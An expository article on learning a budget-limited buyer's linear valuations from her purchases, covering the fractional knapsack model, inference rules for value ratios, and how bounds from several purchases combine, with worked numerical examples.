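# Learning a buyer's linear valuations from purchases made under a budget

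## The buyer, the observer and what is to be learned

Revealed preference is the economic idea that a person's purchases show her tastes. Someone who buys tea when coffee costs the same shows something about how she ranks the two. Learning from revealed preference turns this idea into a forecasting problem, in which an observer watches one buyer shop repeatedly at changing prices and uses her past purchases to predict what she will buy next. The simplest and most studied case is a buyer with a linear valuation, which means that each good has a fixed value per unit to her and a basket is worth the sum of the values of the goods in it.

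Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, describe the observer as a market researcher who sees only a consumer's past purchases. Amin, Cummings and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences*, add a franchise owner who must charge the prices the parent company sets but needs to know how much stock to order. Their examples outside retail include an advertiser with a periodic budget for advertising slots and a worker with limited hours who chooses among paid tasks.

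### The model

A shop offers $n$ goods, one unit of each, and the buyer can take any fraction of a unit. Good $i$ has a posted price $p_i$ per unit. The buyer arrives with a budget $B$ and leaves with a basket $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where each quantity $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1. A unit of good $i$ is worth $v_i \ge 0$ to her, and she picks the basket that solves

$$\max_x \; \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i x_i \le B, \quad 0 \le x_i \le 1.$$

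We write $x^*(p, B; v)$ for the basket she chooses. For fixed $v$, her demand function maps prices and a budget to this basket.

This is the knapsack problem with divisible items. The buyer ranks the goods by value per unit of money, $v_i/p_i$, and works down the list, buying all of each good until her money runs out. This is optimal because if she held some of a lower-ranked good while part of a higher-ranked one was still available, she could gain by moving money from the lower to the higher. Her basket therefore contains whole units of the goods at the top of her list, at most one good in part, and nothing ranked below that. The good she buys in part is called the marginal good.

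Suppose a buyer has hidden values $v_A = 8$, $v_B = 6$ and $v_C = 3$ for three goods, A, B and C. The prices are 4, 2 and 3, and she has 4 to spend. (In this example B is a good; in formulas $B$ is the budget.) Good A gives her 2 units of value per unit of money, good B gives 3, and good C gives 1. So she buys all of good B for 2 and spends the other 2 on half of good A. Her basket is $(\tfrac12, 1, 0)$, worth $4 + 6 = 10$ to her.

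The observer sees the prices, the budget of 4 and the basket $(\tfrac12, 1, 0)$, but not the buyer's valuations of 8, 6 and 3 or the basket's total value of 10. Hiding the total value makes the problem harder. An observer who could ask the buyer what any basket was worth to her would need only $n$ questions, one for each good. Here the observer learns only which basket she chose as the best she could afford, not how much it was worth to her or by how much it beat the alternatives.

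### What each assumption does

The limit of one unit per good lets the observer learn about more than the buyer's top good. Without it, she would spend her whole budget on the good at the top of her list. At the prices above, she would buy two units of good B and nothing else, and the observer would learn which good came first but not the order of the other two. With the limit, she moves on to the next good on her list after buying one unit of the first. But the limit also means that once her budget covers everything in the shop (9 or more, at these prices), she buys everything whatever her values are, so the observer learns nothing about them.

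Leftover money is worth nothing to the buyer. If good C cost 300, a buyer with 10 to spend would still buy all of A and B for 6 and spend the remaining 4 on 1/75 of a unit of C. Her basket therefore shows how the goods compare with one another at their prices, but not whether any of them is worth its price. A buyer who valued her savings would stop buying at some point, and that point would tie her values to a money scale. Amin and colleagues list spending the entire budget among the field's standard assumptions, and it holds here whenever every good has some value to her and the goods together cost at least what she has.

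When several baskets are equally good for the buyer, the model needs a rule for which one she buys. Suppose good A costs 4 and good B costs 3, so that both give her 2 units of value per unit of money, and C still costs 3. With 5 to spend, she gets a total value of 10 however she divides the money between A and B. Even an observer who knew her values exactly could not tell which of these baskets she would buy. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, assume that she takes the cheapest of her best baskets and settles any remaining tie by a fixed order, such as preferring goods earlier in the list. Choosing the cheapest matters only if some good is worthless to her, because otherwise all her best baskets cost the same. For their results on random prices, they also assume that ties have probability zero, which is true, for instance, if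 prices and budgets follow a probability density.

The buyer's values stay the same from one visit to the next, and on each visit she considers only that day's purchase. She does not buy something odd on Monday to mislead the merchant into lowering the price on Tuesday. This is a strong assumption about people who know they are being watched, and the observer relies on it when pooling evidence from many visits as if it all came from one set of values.

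The assumption that the observer knows the budget is milder. Amin and colleagues keep the budget fixed, and they point out that a merchant who did not know it could learn it from a single purchase, because the buyer spends her whole budget. Zadimoghaddam and Roth let the budget change from day to day and include each day's budget in the record.

### Explaining, predicting, recovering

An observer with records of a buyer's purchases could have any of three goals, which are easy to confuse.

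An observer of the buyer's purchases can have three aims. The first is to explain, or rationalise, past purchases by finding any utility function under which each was a best choice at the time. Most of the economic literature is about this, including its best-known result, Afriat's theorem. The second is to predict the next basket. The third, and most ambitious, is to recover the buyer's values themselves.

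Explaining a purchase is by far the easiest task. Given the one purchase above, an observer might guess values of 5, 5 and 1. At prices 4, 2 and 3, this guess ranks good B first, A second and C last, as the buyer does, and it reproduces her basket exactly. But if the price of good B rises to 3.5 and nothing else changes, the same guess gives a wrong prediction. By her true values, good A now gives 2 units of value per unit of money, against about 1.7 for good B, so she spends her whole budget of 4 on one unit of A. The guessed values still rank B first, so the observer predicts that she will buy one unit of B and an eighth of a unit of A. That basket is worth 7 to her, while the one she actually buys is worth 8.

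More purchases would rule out this guess but not others, and for utility functions in general the problem remains however many purchases are observed. Zadimoghaddam and Roth note that the utility functions economists construct to rationalise a record typically take as long to write down as the record itself, so in machine learning terms they overfit.

An observer can predict purchases well without recovering the buyer's values. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 8, 6 and 3, and the observer guesses 7.9, 6 and 3. The observer then ranks A against B wrongly only when the price of A is between about 1.317 and 1.333 times the price of B, and A against C wrongly only when the price of A is between about 2.633 and 2.667 times the price of C. If prices seldom fall in those ranges, the observer will be right nearly every time despite having the wrong value for A. A guess of 80, 60 and 30 is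 further from the true values, yet all its predictions are correct, because multiplying every value by ten doesn't change the rankings. The observer can therefore recover the values only up to a common factor. Balcan and colleagues fix the factor by making the values sum to 1, which turns 8, 6 and 3 into 8/17, 6/17 and 3/17.

Exact recovery also needs an assumption that prediction from random prices does not. Two sets of values can be arbitrarily close and still lead to quite different baskets. Suppose A costs 4, B costs 3, C still costs 3, and the buyer has a budget of 3. If she values A at 8.01, she buys three quarters of a unit of A and no B. If she values A at 7.99, she buys a whole unit of B and no A. To recover the values exactly, an observer therefore has to know that they come from a limited list of possibilities. Amin and colleagues assume that each value is a multiple of a known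 grid step $g$, and Balcan and colleagues assume that each is a fraction that can be written with a fixed number of binary digits.

The right aim depends on what the observer wants to do. The franchise owner ordering stock needs to predict purchases but doesn't need the values themselves. A merchant free to set prices may need the exact ratios between the buyer's values, because the most profitable prices can be very close to prices at which she is indifferent between two goods. A small error about her values can then lead the merchant to set prices at which she buys a different good. *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2018) studies how to take over from an expert whose objective nobody has written down, which only requires making decisions about as good as the expert's, judged by that objective.

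### When a prediction counts as good

Suppose that each day's prices and budget come from some probability distribution $D$, which the observer does not know. The observer sees $m$ purchases and settles on a guess $\hat v$ at the buyer's values. The next day's prices and budget come from the same $D$, and the observer predicts the basket that a buyer with values $\hat v$ would choose. In the definition that Balcan and colleagues use, the observer has learned to predict if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the $m$ purchases,

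$$\Pr_{(p,B) \sim D}\big[\, v \cdot x^*(p,B;\hat v) \ne v \cdot x^*(p,B;v) \,\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $v \cdot x$ is short for the sum of the $v_i x_i$. In words: on a new day the predicted basket is worth exactly as much to the buyer as her real one, except with probability $\varepsilon$.

There are two probabilities because the observer can be unlucky in two ways. The $m$ purchases may be unrepresentative, for example if they all come from days when good C was far too expensive to affect what the buyer chose, and $\delta$ limits the chance of that. Even after a representative sample, the observer will still predict wrongly for some unusual combinations of prices, and $\varepsilon$ limits how often this happens. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's original version uses a single number for both limits.

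The definition requires the same $m$ to work for every distribution $D$ and every buyer with a linear valuation. The smallest such $m$ is the sample complexity of the problem. The guarantee covers only new days drawn from the same distribution as the observed ones, so it no longer applies if the shop changes its pricing policy.

The standard is also all-or-nothing, so the prediction worth 7 when the best basket is worth 8 fails just as an empty basket would. Zadimoghaddam and Roth define a looser standard, under which a prediction passes if its worth is within a small fixed amount of the best. They pair it with richer feedback from the buyer during learning, because a basket that is nearly the best can look nothing like the best one.

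Judging the observer by how well it predicts future purchases is a fairly recent idea. Economists had studied revealed preference since a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, mostly to explain purchases, before Beigman and Vohra posed the prediction problem in *Learning from Revealed Preference* (2006). They proved that no number of purchases is enough to predict buyers in general, but that prediction is possible for buyers whose purchases do not respond too sharply to income. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti restate the second result in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (2022). For such buyers, the number of purchases needed grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, where $\varepsilon$ now bounds the average squared distance between the predicted and the real basket. In 2012, Zadimoghaddam and Roth gave a method for the linear buyer that needs a modest number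 of purchases and a modest amount of computing.

### Where the prices come from

Random prices suit an observer who only watches, but an observer who owns the shop can do better by choosing the prices. Balcan and colleagues let the observer choose both the prices and the budget on each visit, and ask how many purchases the observer needs to see to determine the values exactly, up to the common factor. In Amin and colleagues' version, the merchant controls only the prices, which is closer to what a real shop can do, and wants to learn the values to increase profit. Neither version involves a distribution. Amin and colleagues also count purchases while the merchant is learning the values, but they ultimately measure how far the merchant's average profit falls short of what the best prices would have earned.

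The franchise owner is in a harder position than either of the other two. The owner does not set the prices, which may follow no stable pattern. In the worst case, an opponent picks each day's prices after studying all the observer's earlier predictions. There is then no typical day on which to measure an error rate. Amin and colleagues instead count the days on which the predicted basket differs from the real one. They look for a mistake bound, which is a limit on that count that holds for any sequence of prices, however long.

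An alternative to counting mistakes is to measure regret, the total value lost, by the buyer's own valuation, when the predicted baskets replace her best ones. On the day when good B cost 3.5, the guess of 5, 5 and 1 added one mistake to the count and 1 to the regret. An error between two nearly tied goods would also add one mistake, but hardly any regret. Regret is the usual measure in inverse linear optimization, the general problem of inferring a hidden linear objective from the choices that maximise it, which includes the buyer's problem. Bärmann and colleagues gave methods whose average loss per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, though the total may still grow without limit. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, proved that expected total regret can stay below a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ however long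 the sequence runs, provided that the lists of values and quantities, taken as vectors, have length at most 1. Whether a fast algorithm can achieve this is still an open question.

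## What one basket reveals

Suppose the buyer who values goods A, B and C at 8, 6 and 3 comes back with 5 to spend when the prices are 4, 2 and 2. Good B gives her 3 units of value per unit of money, A gives 2 and C gives 1.5. She buys all of B for 2 and spends the other 3 on three quarters of A. The observer records the prices, the budget and the basket $(0.75, 1, 0)$, and wants to know how far these narrow down her values.

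The answer follows from the proof that buying down the list is best for her. Her task is the fractional knapsack problem, in which items are divisible. Her budget is the knapsack's capacity, and a good's price is its weight. In *0-1 Knapsack problem*, Martello and Toth (1990) credit the solution to Dantzig's *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems* (1957).

### Why buying down the list is best

The gain from moving money up the list is easy to calculate. Suppose two goods in a basket are out of order: good $i$ ranks above good $j$, yet the buyer has some of $j$ and less than a whole unit of $i$. If she moves a small sum of money $m$ from $j$ to $i$, she gives up $m/p_j$ units of $j$ and gains $m/p_i$ units of $i$, so the worth of her basket changes by

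$$m\left(\frac{v_i}{p_i} - \frac{v_j}{p_j}\right) > 0.$$

The new basket costs the same, so the original can't have been her best. The move is possible as long as $m$ is no more than $p_j x_j$, the amount she had spent on good $j$, and no more than $p_i(1 - x_i)$, the cost of the rest of good $i$.

At today's prices, for example, she could have bought all of A for 4 and half of B for 1, a basket worth $8 + 3 = 11$. If she moves 1 unit of money from A to B, she loses 2 units of value and gains 3, which gives the basket she chose, worth 12.

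The same calculation shows that at most one good is marginal when there are no ties. If she bought two goods in part, she could gain by moving money to the higher-ranked one.

So far this only rules out baskets that are out of order. To see that the basket at the end of the list beats everything else she can afford, let $\lambda$ be the marginal good's value per unit of money, let $x$ be her basket, and let $y$ be any other affordable basket. Then

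$$v \cdot y - v \cdot x = \sum_i (v_i - \lambda p_i)(y_i - x_i) + \lambda\,(p \cdot y - p \cdot x).$$

No term on the right is positive. For goods above the marginal one, $v_i - \lambda p_i$ is positive, but she already has the whole unit, so $y_i - x_i$ is zero or negative. For goods below it, both signs are reversed. The marginal good's term is zero, and the last term is at most zero because $x$ uses the whole budget. So $y$ is worth no more than $x$.

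The number $\lambda$ is also what a little more money would be worth to her, per unit. In the example it is 2, since another unit of money would buy a quarter of A, which is worth 2 to her. The observer can see that A is the marginal good but can't see that $\lambda$ is 2.

### The optimality conditions

Balcan and colleagues reach the same result through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for the best point of a constrained problem. The test attaches a multiplier to each constraint: $\lambda$ for the budget, $\alpha_i$ for the limit of one unit of good $i$, and $\beta_i$ for the rule that she can't buy a negative amount. All the multipliers are zero or positive, and a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. At the best basket, every good then satisfies

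$$v_i = \lambda p_i + \alpha_i - \beta_i.$$

Dividing by $p_i$ gives the structure at once. A good she buys in full has $\beta_i = 0$, so its value per unit of money is at least $\lambda$. An unbought good has $\alpha_i = 0$, so its value per unit of money is at most $\lambda$. For a good she buys in part, both are zero and the two are equal. Comparing goods in pairs removes $\lambda$ and leaves the three conditions that Balcan and colleagues list:

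$$
\begin{aligned}
x_i > 0,\; x_j = 0 \;&\Rightarrow\; v_i/p_i \ge v_j/p_j,\\
x_i = 1,\; x_j < 1 \;&\Rightarrow\; v_i/p_i \ge v_j/p_j,\\
0 < x_i, x_j < 1 \;&\Rightarrow\; v_i/p_i = v_j/p_j.
\end{aligned}
$$

When the money runs out exactly at the end of a unit, no good is marginal, so $\lambda$ can be any number between the lowest value per unit of money among the goods she bought and the highest among those she didn't. Amin and colleagues use the latter.

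### The inference rule

For the observer, who works backwards from the basket, all three conditions fit into one rule. It holds for any two goods with positive values:

$$\text{if } x_i > 0 \text{ and } x_j < 1, \text{ then } \frac{v_i}{v_j} \ge \frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

If the buyer bought any of good $i$ when she could still have had more of good $j$, then a unit of $i$ is worth at least as much to her as the amount of $j$ the same money would buy. If she bought some but not all of the available supply of each good, the rule applies in both directions, so the ratio of their values equals the ratio of their prices.

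Applied to the basket $(0.75, 1, 0)$ at prices 4, 2 and 2, the rule gives three bounds:

- She bought B and did not finish A, so $v_B/v_A \ge 2/4$, which means $v_A/v_B \le 2$.
- She bought some A and no C, so $v_A/v_C \ge 4/2 = 2$.
- She bought B and no C, so $v_B/v_C \ge 2/2 = 1$.

The true ratios are about 1.33, 2.67 and 2, so all three bounds hold, none of them tightly.

The bounds allow equality because of ties. If A were worth exactly two units of B, the buyer would be indifferent between them at these prices and might still have bought B first. An observer who knew that she breaks ties in favour of goods earlier in the list could rule this out, because she would have bought A first. *Packing Linear Programs and Fractional Knapsack using Comparison Oracles* (Barat, Barman and colleagues, 2026) assumes that she breaks ties by a fixed order the observer does not know, so equality remains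 possible.

Apart from ties, the bounds contain everything we can learn about her values from the purchase. For baskets with no marginal good, Nguyen and Huynh (2017) state in *Inverse Fractional Knapsack Problem with Profits and Costs Modification* that the basket is a best choice if and only if it uses up the budget and every good in it gives at least as much value per unit of money as every good left out. The calculation with $\lambda$ above covers baskets with a marginal good. Any values that satisfy the bounds make the observed basket a best choice, so we cannot distinguish them from the true values using the purchase alone. In the example, values of 100, 60 and 1 explain the purchase as well as 8, 6 and 3 do.

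The buyer bought $3/4$ of a unit of A because that was all she could buy after spending 2 of her budget of 5 on B. The amount doesn't measure how keen she was on A. With a budget of 5.8, she would have bought 0.95 of a unit, and the observer would have learned the same three bounds.

The rule depends on the goods being divisible, because the proof involves moving a small sum of money between them. Suppose the shop sold only whole units at the same prices. With 5 to spend, the buyer couldn't afford A together with either of the others. She would buy B and C, worth 9 together, rather than A alone, worth 8. An observer who applied the rule would conclude from her buying C and not A that A is worth at most 2 units of C, when it is actually worth about 2.67.

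### A narrower rule

Zadimoghaddam and Roth infer that $v_i/v_j \ge p_i/p_j$ only when the buyer took more of good $i$ than of good $j$ ($x_i > x_j$). The wider rule also applies in all these cases, because $x_i > x_j$ implies that $x_i > 0$ and $x_j < 1$.

If the buyer bought at most one good in part, the two rules give exactly the same bounds, even though the narrower rule seems to give the observer less. Every quantity is then 0 or 1, except possibly one in between, so whenever the wider rule ranks one good above another, she also bought more of the higher-ranked good.

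The rules differ only if she divides her money between tied goods. Suppose A costs 4, B and C cost 3 each, and A and B tie. She spends a budget of 5 on 0.8 of a unit of A and 0.6 of a unit of B. The observer learns from the wider rule that $v_A/v_B$ is exactly $4/3$, but from the narrower rule only that $v_A/v_B \ge 4/3$. If she had bought $5/7$ of a unit of both A and B, the observer would have learned nothing about $v_A/v_B$ from the narrower rule.

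The extra information is useful if the model is right. But exact ties should be rare when prices vary, so a buyer who regularly buys several goods in part probably does not have a linear valuation, and the equality would then be false. Under the narrower rule, the observer infers less from such purchases, though the inequalities can be false too.

### Three tiers

Each basket divides the goods into three tiers: those the buyer took in full, the marginal good, and those she left. Barat and colleagues call these integrally packed, fractionally packed and unpacked. Their observer doesn't see the baskets and learns only which of two baskets, bought at different prices, contains more goods in total. Their method still begins by working out the three tiers on a day when every good costs the same.

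The learning starts with equal prices because the tiers rank goods by value per unit of money, not by value. In the example, the buyer values a unit of A more than a unit of B, but she took B in full and A only in part because A cost twice as much and is not worth twice as much to her. If all three goods had cost 1 and she had 1.5 to spend, she would have bought all of A, half of B and no C, and the observer could have concluded that $v_A \ge v_B \ge v_C$.

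A marginal good makes the record shorter to write down. With $n$ goods, the observer needs only $n - 1$ inequalities, one between the marginal good and each of the others. Suppose good $i$ is in the full tier, $k$ is the marginal good and $j$ is unbought. Then

$$\frac{v_i}{v_j} = \frac{v_i}{v_k} \cdot \frac{v_k}{v_j} \ge \frac{p_i}{p_k} \cdot \frac{p_k}{p_j} = \frac{p_i}{p_j},$$

so the bound between $i$ and $j$ follows from the other two. In the example, $v_A/v_B \le 2$ and $v_A/v_C \ge 2$ already imply $v_B/v_C \ge 1$.

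This shortcut isn't available without a marginal good. If the buyer takes five goods in full and leaves five, the observer needs 25 inequalities, none of which follows from the rest. If five goods are bought in full, one is marginal and four are unbought, nine inequalities are enough. The longer list still contains less information, because it leaves 20 of the 45 pairs of goods unranked, while the shorter list leaves only 16.

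### What stays hidden

The unranked pairs are those with both goods in the same tier. If the buyer took both goods in full, she would have done so whichever came first on her list. If she bought neither, her money ran out before she reached either one.

She doesn't even need to know these rankings herself. Martello and Toth describe a procedure, published by Balas and Zemel in 1980, that finds the best basket without sorting the goods. It takes the median value per unit of money and adds up the prices of all the goods above it. If they cost more than the budget, the goods at or below the median go into the unbought tier. If the budget covers both the goods above the median and those at it, with money to spare, they all go into the full tier. The procedure repeats this step on the remaining goods until it finds where the money runs out. A buyer who shopped this way would get the same basket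 without ever ranking the goods within the full tier.

One purchase can still rule out most rankings of the goods by value per unit of money. Ten goods can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. If the buyer takes five in full, one in part and none of the other four, only $5! \times 4! = 2{,}880$ of those rankings remain possible. In the example, which has three goods and one in each tier, only one ranking remains.

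Even a complete ranking bounds each value ratio on only one side. The observer knows that A is worth at most 2 units of B, but it could be worth a hundredth of a unit. Similarly, A is worth at least 2 units of C but could be worth a thousand. Unless two goods tie, bounding their ratio on both sides takes at least one more purchase at different prices.

Similarly, a purchase that contradicts the observer's guess doesn't show which value was wrong. On the day when the prices were 4, 3.5 and 3, the buyer spent her budget of 4 on one unit of A. Her choice implies $v_A/v_B \ge 4/3.5$, or about 1.14, but the guess of 5, 5 and 1 puts the ratio at 1. The 5 for A may be too low, or the 5 for B too high. Nguyen and Huynh study how to choose the smallest correction using only whole-number changes. They show that it is enough to raise the values of goods in the basket and lower those of goods outside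 it, and they give a method whose running time grows with the square of the number of goods. If fractions are allowed, the smallest correction here is to lower B's value to 4.375. This is a convenient way to revise the guess, but the purchase is no evidence that B's value was the wrong one.

How much the observer learns also depends on the budget. The table shows what the same buyer would buy at prices 4, 2 and 2 under different budgets.

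| Budget | What she buys | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | some or all of B | $v_A/v_B \le 2$, $v_B/v_C \ge 1$ |
| more than 2, less than 6 | all of B, part of A | $v_A/v_B \le 2$, $v_A/v_C \ge 2$, $v_B/v_C \ge 1$ |
| 6 or more, less than 8 | all of A and B, at most part of C | $v_A/v_C \ge 2$, $v_B/v_C \ge 1$ |
| 8 or more | everything | nothing |

The prices determine the numbers in the bounds, and the budget determines which pairs of goods have a bound. We can't compare A with C if the budget is so small that the buyer gets neither, or A with B if it is so large that she buys all of both.

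If prices are capped, a large budget can make the ratio between two goods' values impossible to learn, even when the budget doesn't cover everything at the highest prices. Suppose no price may exceed 1 and the buyer has 2.5 to spend. She would leave some of B unbought only if she first spent her money on goods that give at least as much value per unit of money. B gives her at least 6 per unit of money, so C would have to cost no more than 0.5 to match it. A costs at most 1. After paying for both, she would still have at least 1 left, which is enough for all of B. A similar calculation shows that she always buys all of A, so no series of purchases at permitted prices could show how A compares with B.

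Amin and colleagues encounter such goods when a merchant sets the prices. They point out that the merchant doesn't need the missing values, because the buyer will take these goods at any permitted price, so the merchant charges the maximum. Barat and colleagues want to recover every value ratio, so they have to limit the budget. With prices capped at 1, their limit is roughly the number of goods times the buyer's lowest value divided by her highest. They show that if the budget is even slightly above this limit, some buyers have values that no method can recover from the comparisons their observer sees.

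## Why ratios of values are enough, and how bounds on them combine

All the bounds in the last section were bounds on ratios. Purchases made under a budget can't reveal anything more, because multiplying all the buyer's values by the same positive number $c$ changes nothing she does. For any two baskets $x$ and $y$,

$$(cv)\cdot x \ge (cv)\cdot y \iff v \cdot x \ge v \cdot y.$$

Multiplying all of a buyer's values by the same positive number doesn't change which baskets she can afford or how she ranks them. If several tie for best, a fixed rule that looks only at the baskets and their prices picks the same one. Her purchases therefore stay the same, which is why, as Amin and colleagues point out, no algorithm can learn the exact values.

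Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, make the same argument for any choice with a linear objective, including choices among indivisible options. They study how to forecast the costs in such choices, and they object to judging the forecasts by squared error. By that measure, 80, 60 and 30 is a far worse guess at the buyer's values of 8, 6 and 3 than 5, 5 and 1 is, even though it leads to the correct prediction for every purchase. Wan and Liu instead divide each observed cost vector by its norm before comparing it with the forecast. They also give more weight to vectors with larger norms, because a wrong choice adds more to the total cost when all the costs are larger.

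Regret depends on the scale in the same way. The guess of 5, 5 and 1 led to a basket worth 7 instead of 8, a regret of 1. For a buyer with values ten times as high, the regret would have been 10, and the observer can't tell the two buyers apart. Both lose the same share of the value, one eighth.

Without the scale, $n - 1$ numbers are enough to describe the buyer. If good $r$ has some value to her and the observer knows $v_i/v_r$ for each of the other goods, every other ratio follows by division, since $v_i/v_j = (v_i/v_r)/(v_j/v_r)$. With ten goods, for example, nine ratios determine the ratios for all 45 pairs.

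These ratios determine the whole demand function. The buyer ranks good $i$ above good $j$ exactly when $v_i/v_j > p_i/p_j$, so an observer who knows the ratios can work out what she buys at any prices by ranking the goods and spending her budget on them in that order. The demand function also determines the ratios. Suppose a unit of A is worth 1.3 units of B to one buyer and 1.4 to another. If A costs 1.35 times as much as B, everything else is far too expensive, and neither buyer can afford a whole unit of A or B, then the first buyer spends all her money on B and the second spends all hers on A.

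The ratios of the values contain more information than their order. If a buyer values A, B and C at 8, 6 and 3, adding 10 to each value keeps the order the same but changes the ratios. At prices of 4, 2 and 2, the original buyer gets more value per unit of price from A than from C (2 versus 1.5), but a buyer with values of 18, 16 and 13 gets more from C than from A (6.5 versus 4.5).

### A buyer who can keep her money

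The scale of the values does matter to a buyer who values the money she doesn't spend. Suppose she measures her values in money, has plenty of it, and maximises $v \cdot x - p \cdot x$. She buys good $i$ if its value to her exceeds its price, so a purchase shows that $v_i \ge p_i$ and a refusal shows that $v_i \le p_i$. If the prices are 4, 2 and 2 and her values are 8, 6 and 3, she buys all three goods. If her values were a quarter as high, at 2, 1.5 and 0.75, she would buy none. With a budget of 5 and no use for leftover money, she would buy the same basket in both cases.

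Zhang and Conitzer (2020), in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, describe how a seller can find such values by binary search. If each value is a whole number from 0 to 15, four visits are enough, because each well-chosen price halves the number of possibilities. The seller can search for all the values at once, since the buyer decides on each good separately. The search is harder if the buyer wants at most $k$ goods, because whether she buys one good can then depend on the others. Their method first finds the money value of one good by pricing the others too high for her to buy. It then finds the values of the other goods by comparing them with that one.

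How much she buys can also reveal the scale of her values. *Watch and Learn* (Roth, Ullman and Wu) gives the example of a buyer who values $x$ units of a single good at $\sqrt{x}$ in money. At price $p$ she buys $1/(4p^2)$ units. If she valued the good twice as much, she would buy four times as many units.

If a buyer values leftover money, we can treat money as another good that costs 1 and is worth 1 per unit, and that she can always get more of by spending less. The bound $v_i \ge p_i$ then follows from applying the inference rule to good $i$ and money. So a good's money value is also a ratio, and the buyer with a budget never reveals it because leftover money is worthless to her.

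### How purchases accumulate

Suppose the buyer with values of 8, 6 and 3 made the purchase in the last section on a Monday. On Tuesday the prices are 3, 3 and 1, and she has 3.5 to spend. Good C now gives her 3 units of value per unit of money, A gives about 2.67 and B gives 2. She buys all of C for 1 and spends the other 2.5 on about 0.833 of a unit of A. On Wednesday the prices are 3, 2 and 2, and she has 4 to spend. Good B now gives the most value per unit of money, so she buys all of it for 2 and spends the other 2 on two thirds of a unit of A.

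| Day | Prices of A, B, C | Budget | Basket | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4, 2, 2 | 5 | (0.75, 1, 0) | $v_A/v_B \le 2$, $v_A/v_C \ge 2$, $v_B/v_C \ge 1$ |
| Tuesday | 3, 3, 1 | 3.5 | (0.833, 0, 1) | $v_A/v_B \ge 1$, $v_A/v_C \le 3$, $v_B/v_C \le 3$ |
| Wednesday | 3, 2, 2 | 4 | (0.667, 1, 0) | $v_A/v_B \le 1.5$, $v_A/v_C \ge 1.5$, $v_B/v_C \ge 1$ |

Zadimoghaddam and Roth keep a lower bound $L_{ij}$ and an upper bound $U_{ij}$ on each ratio $v_i/v_j$, starting at 0 and infinity. When a purchase shows that $v_i/v_j \ge p_i/p_j$, they raise $L_{ij}$ to $p_i/p_j$, unless it is already at least that high. They lower $U_{ij}$ in the same way. Only one of the two tables is strictly necessary, because $U_{ij} = 1/L_{ji}$. The bounds never loosen, and the order of the days doesn't matter. After Wednesday the observer knows that

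$$1 \le \frac{v_A}{v_B} \le 1.5, \qquad 2 \le \frac{v_A}{v_C} \le 3, \qquad 1 \le \frac{v_B}{v_C} \le 3.$$

The true ratios are about 1.33, 2.67 and 2.

Some of the nine bounds in the table added no information. Wednesday's purchase showed that A is worth at least 1.5 units of C, but Monday's had already shown that it is worth at least 2. Ties aside, a purchase can narrow the bounds on a pair of goods only if the ratio of their prices falls strictly between the existing bounds, because otherwise the observer already knew which of the two she would rank higher.

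So watching the buyer make the same choice again, at the same prices and with the same budget, doesn't help. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove this for linear problems in general, even when the observations are noisy. One of their examples is a patient with hypertension who records what she eats each day for months. Under their model, more entries give a better estimate of the diet she is aiming for, with an expected error of at most $2\sigma/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ entries, where $\sigma$ measures the size of the noise. But many different objectives would make that diet the best choice, and further entries don't rule out any of them.

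### Chaining the bounds

The observer can improve the lower bound on $v_B/v_C$ without seeing another purchase. Monday's purchase showed that a unit of A is worth at least 2 units of C, and Wednesday's showed that it is worth at most 1.5 units of B. So 1.5 units of B are worth at least 2 units of C, which means that

$$\frac{v_B}{v_C} = \frac{v_A/v_C}{v_A/v_B} \ge \frac{2}{1.5} \approx 1.33.$$

No single purchase showed this. If B costs 1.2 times as much as C, the observer now knows that the buyer will rank B above C, which the direct bounds alone did not establish.

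In general, $v_i/v_j \ge L_{ik}L_{kj}$ for any third good $k$, and a chain can run through any number of goods. To find the best bounds, the observer takes each good $k$ in turn and replaces $L_{ij}$ with $L_{ik}L_{kj}$ wherever the product is larger. After each step, $L_{ij}$ is at least as high as the product of the bounds along any chain from $i$ to $j$ that passes only through goods already used as $k$. Once every good has been used, no chain can improve the table further. This takes about $n^3$ multiplications, however many purchases went into the table. In the example, it changes only the bound between B and C.

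Zadimoghaddam and Roth don't need to chain bounds, because they use any values that satisfy all the direct bounds, and such values satisfy the chained bounds too. But chaining makes these values easier to find. Suppose the observer sets the value of C to 1 and then sets B to 1, which the direct bounds allow. A must then be at least 2 because of C and at most 1.5 because of B, which is impossible. With the chained bounds, the observer would have set B to at least 1.33, and A could have satisfied both of its bounds.

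### Bounds as distances

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. If $u_i = \log v_i$, the bound $v_i/v_j \ge L_{ij}$ becomes

$$u_j - u_i \le -\log L_{ij}.$$

This is a difference constraint, which limits how far one unknown can exceed another. We can draw a point for each good and, for each positive lower bound $L_{ij}$, an arrow from $i$ to $j$ with length $-\log L_{ij}$, which may be negative. The constraints along a path add up, so the length of any path from $i$ to $j$ is an upper limit on $u_j - u_i$, and the shortest path gives the tightest limit. In the example, the arrow from B to C has length 0. The path through A is shorter, with length $0.405 - 0.693 = -0.288$, and gives the bound $e^{0.288} \approx 1.33$ again.

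Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, use the same mathematics to reason about time. Their unknowns are the times of events, and their constraints limit the gaps between those times, for example that a drive to work takes between 30 and 40 minutes. Shifting every event by the same amount leaves the gaps unchanged, just as multiplying every value by the same number leaves the ratios unchanged. They therefore set one time to zero, as an observer might set the value of one good to 1.

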